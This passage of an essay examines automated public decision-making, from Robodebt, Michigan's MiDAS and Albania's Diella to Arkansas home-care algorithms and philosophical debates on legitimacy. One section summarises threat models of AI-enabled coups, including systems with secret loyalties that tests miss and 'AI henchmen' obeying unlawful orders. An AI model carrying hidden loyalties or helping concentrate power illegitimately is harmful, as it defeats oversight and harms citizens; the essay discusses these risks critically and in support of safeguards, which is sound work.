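When a claimant's information conflicted with an employer's, MiDAS sent questions to the claimant's online account, often six months or more after the person had gone back to work and stopped checking it. If the claimant did not answer, the system recorded a finding of fraud and added a penalty of 400% plus 12% interest, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a bill of $5,000 before interest. Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a trade union federation's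 account, adds that most people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds or part of their wages.

When the state reviewed the computer's fraud findings, 93% were wrong, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2017). A larger review, covering October 2013 to August 2015, put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, the engineer Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Together these rates imply about 44,000 wrongful accusations.

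The agency's managers had plenty of warning. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), citing the Auditor General's audit, reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 and that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. In the autumn of 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. But a second audit in April 2016 found that the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

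It took about two years to stop the automated findings and nearly a decade to compensate claimants. The state reassigned the agency's director in 2017 and refunded about $21 million in that period. It also argued for years that claimants could not sue it for damages, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024.

### What the failures show about automation

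None of these systems resembled the AI agents that governments now plan to use. Robodebt's central error was a division that anyone could do on paper, and MiDAS treated people who didn't respond as guilty. Only the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model, and its officials still handled the cases. In Australia and the Netherlands, people understood the harmful rules well enough to object to them in writing. The scandals are therefore poor evidence that complex or opaque models make government unaccountable.

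Political choices also drove much of the harm. Australia's cabinet wanted savings, the Dutch parliament wanted to be tough on fraud, and Michigan's law allowed penalties of four times the debt. A government with the same aims could have treated people badly without software. The Dutch case is the clearest example, since officials could have applied the all-or-nothing rule to paper files.

But they could not have applied it to as many people. Investigating a discrepancy by hand takes staff time, which limits how many people the agency can accuse. It also means an official could discover an innocent explanation. Robodebt removed both safeguards, and the forecast number of cases rose almost fortyfold. The government could now accuse someone with very little effort, and recipients had to do the laborious work of finding the payslips that officials had once requested.

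MiDAS provides the closest thing to a comparison, with an error rate of 85% without staff and 44% with them. This does not prove that human involvement halved the errors, because the cases staff handled may have differed from the start. Even so, a 44% error rate means that staff involvement fell far short of a proper check.

The cases also cannot show how often automation goes wrong, because parliaments and auditors investigate disasters rather than systems that work. The three cases support a narrower conclusion, that automation lets a bad rule reach far more people before anyone with the power to stop it is forced to look. In Australia, the officials and ministers who might have stopped it had reason not to look, because admitting that the method was unlawful would have meant losing the budget savings.

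### Are "ethics sinks" a design choice?

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that people create "ethics sinks" through decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it. An ethics sink is an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people mistakenly treat a machine as something that can bear it. An agency can lose track of responsibility even with a simple calculation, but in their view AI does not create ethics sinks by its nature, so AI agents that act on their own will not necessarily make the problem worse.

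Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy of unelected officials is legitimate insofar as one can trace responsibility for its acts through a chain of people to elected representatives. This works because people respond to penalties. Officials fear losing rank, income or freedom, which gives superiors and courts some influence over what they do. An AI system may respond to incentives too, but its operator can remove that response, erase the system's memory or replace it. Some philosophers have proposed modifying or deleting software as a form of censure. Schmitz and Bryson reply that calling this "responsibility" makes as much sense as holding a fly responsible by swatting it.

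Officials may be able to answer for an AI system, and so keep this chain intact, even if they do not understand how it works inside. Schmitz and Bryson distinguish such understanding from checking whether the system does its job. If software marks the points on which two documents disagree, a person can check the marks by reading both documents. Managers supervise employees in much the same way, without knowing what happens in their brains.

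They set three conditions for using AI legitimately in a bureaucracy:

1. Clear and just lines of accountability must run to humans for every decision that AI affects. Those people need real room to act as well as something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone has only something to lose.
2. Humans must be able to verify that a system's outputs are correct and appropriate where they are used.
3. An agency should introduce AI only where it does not weaken either the faithful execution of laws or "stewardship", the civil service's role in keeping the state stable and capable over the long term. Stewardship depends partly on officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question an instruction.

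The second condition is easier to meet for some tasks than for others. An official can check whether a letter quotes Maria's doctor correctly. But if a model gives a claimant a 30% risk of fraud, no investigation of that claimant can show that 30% was right, because she either committed fraud or did not. An analyst can test the score only across many cases. Schmitz and Bryson partly allow for this by asking for verification within a range of certainty set in advance. So the person who can fairly answer for the score is whoever approved its error rate, not the caseworker who received it.

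Robodebt poses a more serious difficulty for the framework. Staff could check the calculation by hand, and some did. Ministers and heads of department were legally responsible throughout. Nobody seems to have thought the software was a moral agent, so by Schmitz and Bryson's definition Robodebt was not quite an ethics sink. It failed their first condition mainly in practice, because those responsible could go on for years without facing consequences. The conditions describe an accountable system well, but they give a government no reason to build one when an unaccountable system saves money. Schmitz and Bryson could fairly reply that this supports their main claim, since all of those failures were human decisions that a better-designed institution might have prevented. Judging by the three scandals, they are right that the technology did not make the loss of accountability inevitable, but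 too optimistic if they expect knowing the right design to be enough.

### Who is responsible for Diella?

Albania has come closer than any other country to presenting software as a public official. Diella began as a chatbot on the government's online services portal in January 2025. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Its avatar, a woman in traditional dress, soon addressed parliament by video and described itself as constitutional. If citizens came to believe that Diella decided tenders and bore the blame for them, it would be an ethics sink in Schmitz and Bryson's sense.

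Article 2 of the Albanian president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", and the decree listed no minister called Diella, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains. The constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Rama relied on the decree in parliament when he gave Diella the floor during his own speaking time, on the ground that it formed part of his responsibilities.

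Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, but a majority rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. 24 Orë's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports that the court's reasoned decision, which followed in November, described Diella as an AI platform and not an official. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that the decrees had created no new ministry.

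The government won the case because Diella, though called a minister, has no legal power. The court also found that the opposition members lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and that the decrees had no legal effect of their own for it to review. The court said clearly that responsibility stays with humans, but it did not have to apply that principle to a decision that had harmed anyone.

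Such a decision may be some way off. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella decided anything, and in August 2026 Rama was still saying that it would eventually help evaluate tenders. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, described bringing AI into procurement as an aim for the following autumn, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a notice from MIA, the government's information agency. Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to join Diella in a new procurement system.

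If that system ever rejects a company's bid unlawfully, the court's reasoning implies that the public body running the tender must answer for the rejection, just as it would without AI. Rama answers to parliament for how Diella works. Parliament can judge his answer only if it knows what data the system uses and who supervises it, and by October 2025 the government had disclosed neither.

It will also need to know who can change the system. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, of taking kickbacks and rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation does not establish that anyone tampered with Diella. But although software cannot take a bribe, the few people who control its instructions can, and bribing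 them might be an easier way to fix many tenders at once than bribing a different evaluation panel each time.

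## Do officials supply something that automation removes?

Rigging many tenders by bribing evaluation panels is hard because every panel includes people who can judge the bids for themselves and refuse the money. Two arguments hold that officials provide a similar safeguard in government, even where software would decide individual cases just as accurately. One is based on what officials know, and the other on their ability to refuse.

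### Why legislatures trust agencies

The US Constitution gives all legislative powers to Congress, yet federal agencies write binding rules and decide millions of claims. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that in an increasingly complex society Congress "simply cannot do its job" unless it can delegate power under broad directions. An agency can build expertise that a few hundred legislators lack, adapt when conditions change, and treat unusual cases differently.

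Calo and Citron think that if an agency hands its decisions to software its staff can neither understand nor adjust, it loses the qualities that justified its power to decide. Congress could buy the software itself, they argue, and would not need the agency as an intermediary.

The same reasoning applies to Maria's municipality. Parliament left the number of care hours open because Jonas and his colleagues know more than legislators about broken hips and how much help a daughter can give. If the municipality replaces their judgement with a purchased formula that none of its staff can explain, parliament may reasonably ask why it shouldn't write a formula into the law, where voters could at least read it.

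Calo and Citron see ordinary outsourcing as different because a private contractor can still be an expert who uses discretion and gives reasons. They worry about arrangements in which nobody does. Their argument therefore depends on the factual claim that agencies adopt software they don't understand, and their fullest evidence for it comes from Arkansas.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for care at home for some disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. Home care costs the state about $18,000 a year per person, compared with about $50,000 for a nursing home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and set the weekly hours of care, up to 56 for younger adults. From 2013 the nurse filled in a computer questionnaire of more than 280 items but still decided the hours, as Legal Aid of Arkansas'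 *ARChoices* explains.

In January 2016 Arkansas merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of care each person received. Nurses still visited and asked the questions, but software used some of the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The change removed the nurses' judgement but kept their visits, so Calo and Citron aren't quite right to describe it as an algorithm replacing the visit.

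Officials expected the software to be cheaper and free of favouritism. They also had to satisfy a federal regulator, which, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, approved the merged programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been receiving the full 56 hours. At her 2016 assessment she learned that she would get 32, although her condition had not improved. When she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Almost half of the people in the programme lost hours after the change, according to the Eighth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). The seven who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department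 of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, worked out what the software did by comparing its code and handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. He found that it treated a person whose foot had been amputated as having no foot problems. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone.

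In October 2016, during a federal trial, De Liban asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to work through the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. After he did, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had made a mistake. The company that installed the software had used a version that ignored diabetes. A separate coding error gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The agency had not noticed either problem before the lawsuit. Fries accepted that there were probably other errors but offered no systematic way to find them.

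Calo and Citron write that the federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them. The Eighth Circuit later described a narrower order, which found the notices to beneficiaries inadequate and required the state to explain each cut in plain terms. The agency rewrote its notices and started using the algorithm again.

The state case went further. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the agency had not properly disclosed the change in method when it consulted the public on its new rules. He barred it from using the algorithm on anyone until it adopted the rules correctly. Within days the agency got a legislative committee's approval for an emergency rule with the same method, and Griffen held the agency in contempt. Calo and Citron cite the contempt finding, but the state supreme court had already reversed it, holding that the agency had adopted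 the emergency rule lawfully, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The chief justice dissented, writing that the agency "appears to have circumvented" Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

De Liban wanted the state to let nurses set the hours again. In June 2018 a federal Medicaid official, George Failla, wrote that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban replied that Failla was answering a slanted letter from the state and that federal rules did not require an algorithm. During the dispute, 870 applications went unprocessed and 1,360 people waited for their annual assessment.

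Arkansas switched to a technically simpler system in January 2019, but the new system classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Many lost their care immediately, although the law let those who appealed promptly keep it during the appeal. Three of them sued state officials personally, and in 2022 the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss the claims. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to repair its appeals process.

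Arkansas is good evidence for Calo and Citron's factual claim, and so is Idaho, which built its own tool for setting home-care budgets. More than 18% of the records behind that tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The agency knew that up to 15% of recipients would get too little money, and it never checked how many did. When lawyers questioned its staff about who had built what, "everybody pointed a finger at somebody else".

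It is less clear that ignorance of the software caused most of the harm in Arkansas. The algorithm sorted people into groups, but the state decided how many hours of care each group would get. Legal Aid says the agency admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. An agency that fully understood the code could have set the hours just as low. The simpler system of 2019 removed many people from the programme altogether. Each state designs its own rules on who qualifies for home care and how much they receive, as Osman, Paul and Weil point out in *Calculated Need*, a comparison of five states.

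Calo and Citron acknowledge that their examples come from lawsuits, so the systems they describe may be the worst in use, or the few that somebody had the means to challenge.

### How consistent are the officials?

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr defended automation in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). American courts allow Congress to delegate power to an agency if Congress gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr argued that machine learning meets this test easily, because a learning algorithm cannot run until someone states its goal in mathematical terms. They added that an algorithm, unlike a private company that receives public power, has no interests of its own. Calo and Citron reply that Coglianese and Lehr apply the legal test for delegation without asking why the law permits delegation.

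*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) answers that objection better. If agencies deserve power because of their expertise, software that makes their decisions more accurate strengthens their claim to it. Coglianese cites the federal Veterans Administration, which uses an algorithm to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide, because experienced psychiatrists are poor at predicting this. Staff also do not have to understand how every instrument works. An inspector who fines a food company for a warm storeroom must show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it measures temperature.

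Software may also follow the legislature more closely than officials do. A national programme depends on thousands of officials, and some of them will depart from the law or neglect their work. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges hearing disability benefit appeals in one Social Security Administration office. One granted fewer than 10% of claims and another more than 90%. Three granted no more than 30%, and three others more than 70%.

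When two judges grant similar claims at very different rates, many of their decisions must be wrong. Suppose each judge hears 100 claims, and one grants 10 while the other grants 90. If 50 people in each group qualify, the first judge has wrongly refused at least 40 claims and the second has wrongly approved at least 40, so at least 80 of the 200 decisions, or 40%, are wrong. Changing the number of qualified people does not reduce this minimum. If 30 in each group qualify, the strict judge makes at least 20 errors and the generous one at least 60, which is again 80 in total. For judges who grant 30% and 70%, the minimum error rate is 20%.

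The calculation assumes that every claim has one right answer and that the judges hear comparable cases. The second assumption is reasonable within one office, since the agency generally assigns cases in rotation. On these figures, software that was wrong 15% of the time would do better than either pair of judges. But Michigan's experience with MiDAS shows that nobody can assume software will be that accurate.

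Coglianese therefore defends only automation that an agency has tested. Before switching over, the agency could run the software on a random sample of cases while officials decide the same cases independently, then ask a panel of experts to examine the disagreements. Arkansas fell well short of this standard, since it ran the wrong version of its algorithm until a court trial exposed the mistake. The test also needs officials who can decide cases well. An agency might run the first test with the nurses it already employs, but no longer have enough of them to repeat it when the formula changes five years later.

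How far accuracy can replace expertise also depends on the decision. Doctors can check predictions of suicide risk against what later happens to a large group of patients. No later event can show that Maria needed seven hours of care a week rather than six. The town can find out whether she fell or went unwashed, but someone still has to decide how much risk and discomfort it should accept on her behalf. A tool for setting care hours can be consistent, but its results can't be checked against a correct number that exists independently of that judgment.

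The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Calo and Citron want agencies to keep using technology where it adds to their expertise, citing a North Carolina police department that used machine learning to identify officers at risk of misconduct. They also accept that officials could become experts in the systems they run, though after two decades of evidence they doubt many will. Their argument is strong against an agency that buys a system and never checks it, but it doesn't count against one that tests its software and retains enough skilled people to keep testing it.

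### Empathy

Coglianese concedes that something could be lost even if automation made government more accurate, fair and accountable. Officials can listen to people and acknowledge what they are going through, and he thinks government owes people this when its decisions can change their lives. The leading American test of fair procedure gives empathy almost no weight. It balances what the person stands to lose, how many errors more procedure would prevent, and what that procedure would cost the government, so accurate and cheap software would pass easily.

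He does not want courts to create a right to a human decision, because that would preserve the inconsistency of judges like those in the Social Security office for the sake of empathy that many of them may not show. He suggests a right to human empathy instead. Software would decide, and an official would explain the result, hear the person out and help with the next step. Officials might have more time for this than they do now. One study he cites found that US federal employees spend only 2% of their working time communicating with people outside their own agencies.

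Tammy Dobbs's assessment shows how such a right could fail. An assessor came to her home, asked how she managed and heard her objections, but had no power over her hours of care, so any sympathy the assessor felt made no difference to the cut. A listener would need at least the authority to suspend the decision until someone had checked it, and the arrangement would then begin to resemble human review.

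Empathy can also make decisions less fair. If a nurse with a fixed budget gives five extra hours of care to a client she likes, she has less left for one she finds rude. Arkansas said its old system invited such favouritism, but beneficiaries replied that the state had produced no evidence of it.

### Stability and refusal

The second argument is that officials are valuable for their independence. It concerns stewardship, the long-term care of the state. Schmitz and Bryson consider this one of the two purposes of a civil service, and the other is carrying out legislation faithfully.

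The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in 2020 that the rigidity people complain about in civil services has advantages. It keeps daily services running when governments change, allows planning beyond the next election, and corrects governments that go too far in one direction. In his view, courts cannot do this because they wait for cases, and legislatures are too impulsive and focused on the short term.

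The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argued in 2017 that stewardship also depends on officials having different outlooks. One caseworker is strict about rules, another worries about clients who can't cope, and a third wants to clear the queue. Each notices things the others miss. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2023 that AI most resembles the indifferent type of official in Zacka's account, and that using the same system everywhere would remove this variety. Schmitz and Bryson think even this view is optimistic, because an AI system may favour the company that provides it.

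Suppose Maria's council, short of money, unlawfully orders that nobody with an adult child living nearby may receive care. If 40 caseworkers get the order, some will obey, but one may ask the legal department, another may call the ombudsman, and a third may keep granting hours. If an AI agent decides the claims, the council needs only one person to change the agent's instructions, and the new policy can apply to every claim that afternoon.

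Schmitz and Bryson describe the result as a trade-off. A badly run agency can improve at both of its purposes, for instance by replacing lost paper files with records that officials and auditors can search. In a well-run agency, a change that helps staff carry out new policies faster and more completely is likely to weaken their ability to slow harmful policies. They conclude that an agency that adopts AI should keep enough people, with enough autonomy and different enough outlooks, to get through a crisis and remember how the work is done.

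The variety among caseworkers that Zacka describes is partly the same thing as the inconsistency that troubles Coglianese. If caseworkers differ in what they notice and care about, Maria's hours will depend on which of them she gets. But a municipality could keep the benefit Zacka describes without having every official set hours independently. It could use one formula for ordinary claims and still let all 40 caseworkers see the results, challenge the formula and refuse to apply it where doing so would break the law.

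Some historical cases suggest that officials' ability to refuse orders is valuable. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants in the ministries refused to work for them and the central bank would not release money. These refusals and a general strike ended the coup within days. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the US tax service a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. He took it to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and he locked it in a safe.

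Officials often fail as a check, however. After a purge in 1933, most of the German civil service worked for Hitler's government. Government lawyers objected to Robodebt and to the treatment of Dutch parents, but their objections stopped neither. A written objection is a weak check if its author's superiors can ignore it. Kapp failed because many people whose work he needed refused to do it.

### Rulers who no longer need officials

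Several writers took up this last point in 2025, as AI agents became able to do more office work. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that seizing power used to require the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI able to replace those people would remove this obstacle. They describe three dangers: a head of government could staff the state with AI systems loyal only to that leader, someone could build in a secret loyalty that tests do not detect, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. They recommend that governments and AI companies audit systems for hidden loyalties, write rules against systems that serve one individual, and share access to powerful capabilities among several institutions.

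Under the theory of the unitary executive, the US Constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president's control. In practice, no president can supervise around two million civilian employees, most of whom know far more about their own work than the White House does. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could make such control real. Systems that apply the president's preferences could monitor officials' decisions throughout the government or make the decisions themselves, without anyone having to break a law or stage a coup.

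These arguments concern what could happen, and no government has yet replaced enough officials to test them. The loss they describe would not show up in error rates. Involving many officials makes an obviously unlawful decision difficult to carry out, though it also makes it difficult to find out who is responsible for a wrong one.

One response is to build refusal into the software. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. Otherwise, they warn, agents could become "AI henchmen" that obey any order and that punishment could not deter. They suggest that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person, and they consider it especially important that agents exercising government power follow the law.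 Anthropic included a related idea in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier or an official might refuse.

### When resistance is undemocratic

When unelected officials like Jonas resist, they may be defying voters as well as their superiors. If a new council wins office by promising more generous care, colleagues of his who think families should look after their own parents can delay applications, demand more documents and interpret the new rules as narrowly as possible. The same habits that protected Maria from an unlawful order would then deprive her of care her neighbours had voted for. Until 1965, registrars in parts of the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, even though the Constitution had guaranteed them that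 right since 1870.

Max Weber thought an ideal civil servant should carry out a superior's orders as if they matched his own convictions. Supporters of a strong presidency make a similar point about the US executive branch, where voters choose only the president and vice-president. In their view, AI that made officials follow lawful instructions would reduce the democratic deficit.

Refusing an unlawful order is much easier to defend than obstructing an unwelcome one. An official who refuses to break the law is enforcing what an elected legislature decided, and a court can rule on whether she was right. Schmitz and Bryson go further and worry that AI could weaken a bureaucracy's resistance to "even 'legitimate' bouts of policy extremism". Officials who block a lawful policy that voters chose need some authority beyond their own opinion that it is extreme. They can reasonably warn ministers,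 put their objections on record or resign. Slowing a policy down long enough for parliament and the public to notice what it does is also defensible, as long as elected politicians have the final say.

Law-following AI seems to fit this distinction well, since it would refuse unlawful orders and carry out lawful ones that an official might have obstructed. The hard part is deciding what the law requires. If each agency's own lawyers decide, the AI will refuse very little. If the developer decides, a private company will be interpreting public law for the government. When caseworkers read a vague provision in different ways, their manager can see that the question is open. Thousands of copies of one model will probably read it the same way, so a manager may get no such warning if they are all wrong.

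If such an agent had reached the same conclusion as the Australian government's own lawyers and refused to raise debts from averaged income, its refusal would have been harder to ignore than a memo, though the department could have looked for software that complied. In the Dutch scandal, an agent that followed the law as the highest court read it would have kept sending the bills, because that court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule.

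## Can an accurate decision that nobody can explain be legitimate?

Suppose Maria's municipality buys software that obeys the law and outperforms its staff. When experienced nurses review old cases, they agree with the software's care hours more often than with Jonas's. But neither the municipality nor the supplier can explain why the software gave Maria six hours instead of seven. Several philosophers think she would still have grounds for complaint, and so would her neighbours.

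### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

The philosopher David Estlund posed a similar puzzle about human experts. If good results make government legitimate, the people who know best should presumably run it. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge public decision-making by its outcomes.
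2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at recognising good outcomes.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the power.
4. Government is therefore more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite runs it.

Estlund called rule by experts an epistocracy and rejected it, arguing that producing better results doesn't give someone a right to rule. In his view, a government must be able to justify its procedures to the people they bind, using reasons those people can understand. Experts may fail this test even when they are right, because they can't always explain what they know in terms others can follow.

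Danaher makes a parallel argument about "algocracy", meaning government organised around algorithms that shape what people within it can know and do:

1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

He compares this to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whatever shelf has space, so books may end up beside saucepans. The workers know that the system saves space, but they can't find anything without the computer. He thinks public decisions could become similarly hard for people to understand, because agencies and suppliers keep their programs secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new program depends on many older ones.

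The first premise is harder to defend. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to identify likely tax evaders, though he does not expect them to follow every calculation. Yet few pensioners could explain how the state calculated their pension, and most people rely on experts to interpret the laws that bind them. Danaher regards this as a compromise that we should overcome if we can. Read strictly, his premise would imply that much of ordinary government is illegitimate. It is more plausible if a loss of understanding counts against a system without always being decisive. Danaher comes close to this view when he says that we must weigh the loss against benefits such as catching more tax evaders.

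He doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers cannot assess reasoning that no human can follow. If only specialists can follow the reasoning, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back epistocracy. He also considered giving each citizen an AI assistant to interpret government algorithms. He thought this would soon be possible, and it is now cheap. Maria could ask a chatbot about her letter, and if the municipality used a published rule, the answer might help her a great deal. But if the municipality used a black box, a chatbot without access to it could only guess at how it works.

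*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate people's rights or its obligations to them. The article adds that algorithms do not seem to be bound by these obligations as human rulers are, so critics of algocracy need new arguments. The first point is right, and it explains why an opaque program for scheduling road repairs troubles few people. The second matters less for a municipality, because it still has the same obligations to Maria as it did before it bought the software.

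### Why the public needs reasons

A government may owe people publicity, which in political philosophy means that they can know the reasons for public decisions. Thomas Christiano argued in 2008 that a government must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests, so nobody should have to take equal treatment on trust. Agencies and courts also get their authority largely from carrying out what the legislature decided, and citizens can't check that they are doing so without knowing the reasons for their decisions.

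Publicity therefore requires an agency to have reasons that connect the law to the facts of the particular case, and to make those reasons available to the person affected and to others with a stake in the decision. A black box makes such reasons hard to provide, but an agency using a transparent model can still lack them. Suppose the police fined a woman for speeding because she drove a sports car and sports cars are often caught speeding. Everyone would understand the reason, but it would not show that she had driven too fast. Similarly, if a model cut Maria's hours because people in her postcode usually manage with less help, that would not show that she could.

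This objection is stronger when the state blames someone than when it offers help. The state needs evidence of what a driver did before it can fine her. To plan Maria's care, it has to estimate how likely she is to fall next winter, and her doctor would also base that estimate on what happened to similar patients. But the doctor can revise the estimate after seeing Maria climb the stairs, whereas a model can only use the information its designers chose to collect.

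In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them secretly and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish but cannot prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority, because people must be able to find out who holds power over them and whether those people are keeping within its limits.

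He thinks governments owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person a decision affects. Maria's neighbours have a complaint if nobody can explain how the municipality sets care hours, even if her six hours are exactly right. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn what rules and data the software uses, who authorised it, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision. Elected representatives could receive the details in confidence if publishing them would help people cheat.

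Most patients would choose a drug that works over a less effective one that doctors understand better, which suggests that accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar answers that medicine has safeguards that government often lacks. Trials can measure whether the drug works, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. The municipality, by contrast, saves money on every hour of care it refuses. The nurses' panel is also weaker evidence than a drug trial, because it shows that the software agrees with nurses, not that its results are correct.

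### Who gave them the power?

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that much of this debate addresses the wrong question. They use Lazar's distinction between who may exercise power, how they should exercise it, and what they should use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern the last two. Someone who would manage a friend's savings better than the friend does still has no right to take over the account. Public approval does not give an institution the right to exercise power either, since people can be mistaken about whether it deserves that right.

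Stone and Mittelstadt make the same criticism of Calo and Citron, who argued that agencies lose their claim to power when they stop understanding their own software. They reply that expertise affects how well an agency decides, not whether it may decide. This is only partly fair, because if a legislature gave an agency power on condition that it use its expertise, an agency without any has broken that condition. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that breaking such conditions makes a use of power illegitimate.

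They also assume that a body with legitimate power does not need new permission each time it buys a computer. New power, however, must be justified. Parliament gave the municipality the right to set Maria's hours, but it gave no such right to a supplier whose default settings determine how much a relative's help counts. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three ways in which such power might become legitimate.

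To make such a decision legitimate, consent would have to be informed and voluntary. Maria cannot give informed consent to a system that nobody can explain, and her consent would not be voluntary because she has no other municipality to turn to. People with little money usually have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to face a system they had not freely accepted. Consent might justify using such a system for a minor service that people can easily do without.

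Public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls, requires power to be justified by reasons that no reasonable person would reject. Rawls applied this to the basic terms of a constitution, such as equal political rights. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle the details of software, because reasonable people disagree about, for example, how many innocent claimants an agency should investigate to catch one more fraud.

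They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters would not have to choose a model's settings. Parliaments already authorise insurance companies and set conditions for them, but let them price each policy, and could treat the designers of public software similarly. Citizens never have fully equal influence because wealth and education are unequal, but even imperfect authorisation provides some legitimacy.

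### May a parliament authorise a black box?

If legitimacy depends on authorisation, parliament could apparently pass a law that allows municipalities to use software nobody can explain. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which carries little weight if people do not know what they are agreeing to or cannot withdraw it. But members of parliament could meet that standard without understanding how the model works internally. They would need to know what the software is for, what data it uses, how often the nurses disagreed with it, which groups would lose hours, and how to stop it. A law stating only that municipalities "may use AI" would give them almost none of this information.

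Even when an algorithm is properly authorised, the public may not get the explanation it most needs. In 2020 the United Kingdom cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades, based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and strong students at large state schools suffered most. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk points out that the education secretary had authorised the algorithm, and that it followed rules and did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. She thinks it would have passed Lazar's tests. People still rejected it because they thought it unfairly favoured private schools.

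The algorithm was not opaque, so the case is of little use for judging opaque systems, but it shows what kind of explanation people can use. Telling each student how to get a better grade would have hidden the pattern across schools. A full list of variables and weights would have been hard for most people to interpret. It helped people to learn that officials had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and to see which schools lost out from that choice. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

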